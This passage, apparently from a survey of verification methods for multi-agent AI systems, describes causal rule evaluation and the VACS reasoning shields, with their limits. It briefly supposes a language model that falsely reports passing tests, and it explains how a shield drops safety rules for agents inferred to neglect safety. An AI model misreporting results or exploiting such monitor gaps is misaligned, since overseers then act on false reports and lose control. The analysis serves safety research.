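To evaluate such rules, each agent counts the events it knows of for every other agent and stores the latest values that the rules need. It attaches these counts and values to every message. The receiver compares the counts and keeps the newer entry for each agent. For example, the committer may already know of the test agent's third event, a failure, when a delayed message from a coordinator arrives that reflects only the second event, a pass. The committer keeps the failure because its count is higher.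 Without the counts, it might mistake the pass for the latest result.

Bollig proves that the value each agent computes in this way always equals the rule's meaning for that agent's causal past. The proof assistant Lean has checked the main theorem, but not the table-based data structures that a running program would use. The theorem assumes that each message delivers the sender's information intact. The example also assumes that each reviewing agent handles one version at a time and resets its status when it starts a new one. The proof does not cover whether the statuses are true, so if a language model wrongly reports that the tests passed, the rule is evaluated as if they had.

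The logic makes a decision consistent with what the agent knows, but this may not be enough for safety. At the crossing, a robot could correctly evaluate a rule such as "go if the last message from B said it was parked" and still collide with B. B would need to promise to stay parked, as in a contract. Similarly, the committer could ask the test agent to finish all its tests on a version before reporting a pass, and not start any more afterward.

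### Shields for agents that reason together

Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *VACS*, apply contracts to panels of agents that answer questions together, such as medical questions. The agents may have different priorities, such as rigour or brevity. The system infers each agent's priorities from its past behaviour and gives each agent its own shield.

The shield breaks the agent's written reasoning into steps, each with an operation and a claim, and checks each step against rules. For example, earlier steps must support the claim, and nothing may contradict an established fact. If a step fails, the shield generates alternatives, discards those that break a rule, and picks the one closest to the original that has good factual support. If no alternative passes, the agent abstains.

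For the shields to protect the panel as a whole, three things must hold:

- If the messages an agent receives meet agreed conditions, its own steps satisfy its rules.
- If all the agents satisfy their rules, their messages meet the agreed conditions.
- If all the agents satisfy their rules, the panel's reasoning is consistent.

The first two conditions depend on each other, and Zhang and colleagues avoid a circular argument by induction over rounds, much as Adalat and colleagues do over time steps. The induction requires all agents to act in synchronized rounds, so the guarantee does not cover agents that exchange messages at any time. The agents must also share a vocabulary that the verifier can check, and the shield can choose only among the alternatives it has generated. Zhang and colleagues state that they do not offer a complete proof covering the language models. The argument also depends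 on correctly translating free text into structured steps, a kind of translation that also caused trouble for VeriGuard's extraction.

In small tests, the panels correctly answered 85.4% of medical, 95.0% of mathematical and 90.0% of cybersecurity questions, with almost no logical inconsistencies. Consistency did not ensure correctness, since about one in seven medical answers was wrong.

Each shield enforces only the rules whose inferred weight for its agent exceeds a threshold, and this design choice weakens the safety guarantee. The rule against violating a task's hard constraints belongs to the priority called safety. If the system infers that an agent gives little weight to safety, that agent's shield omits the rule, although that agent needs it most.
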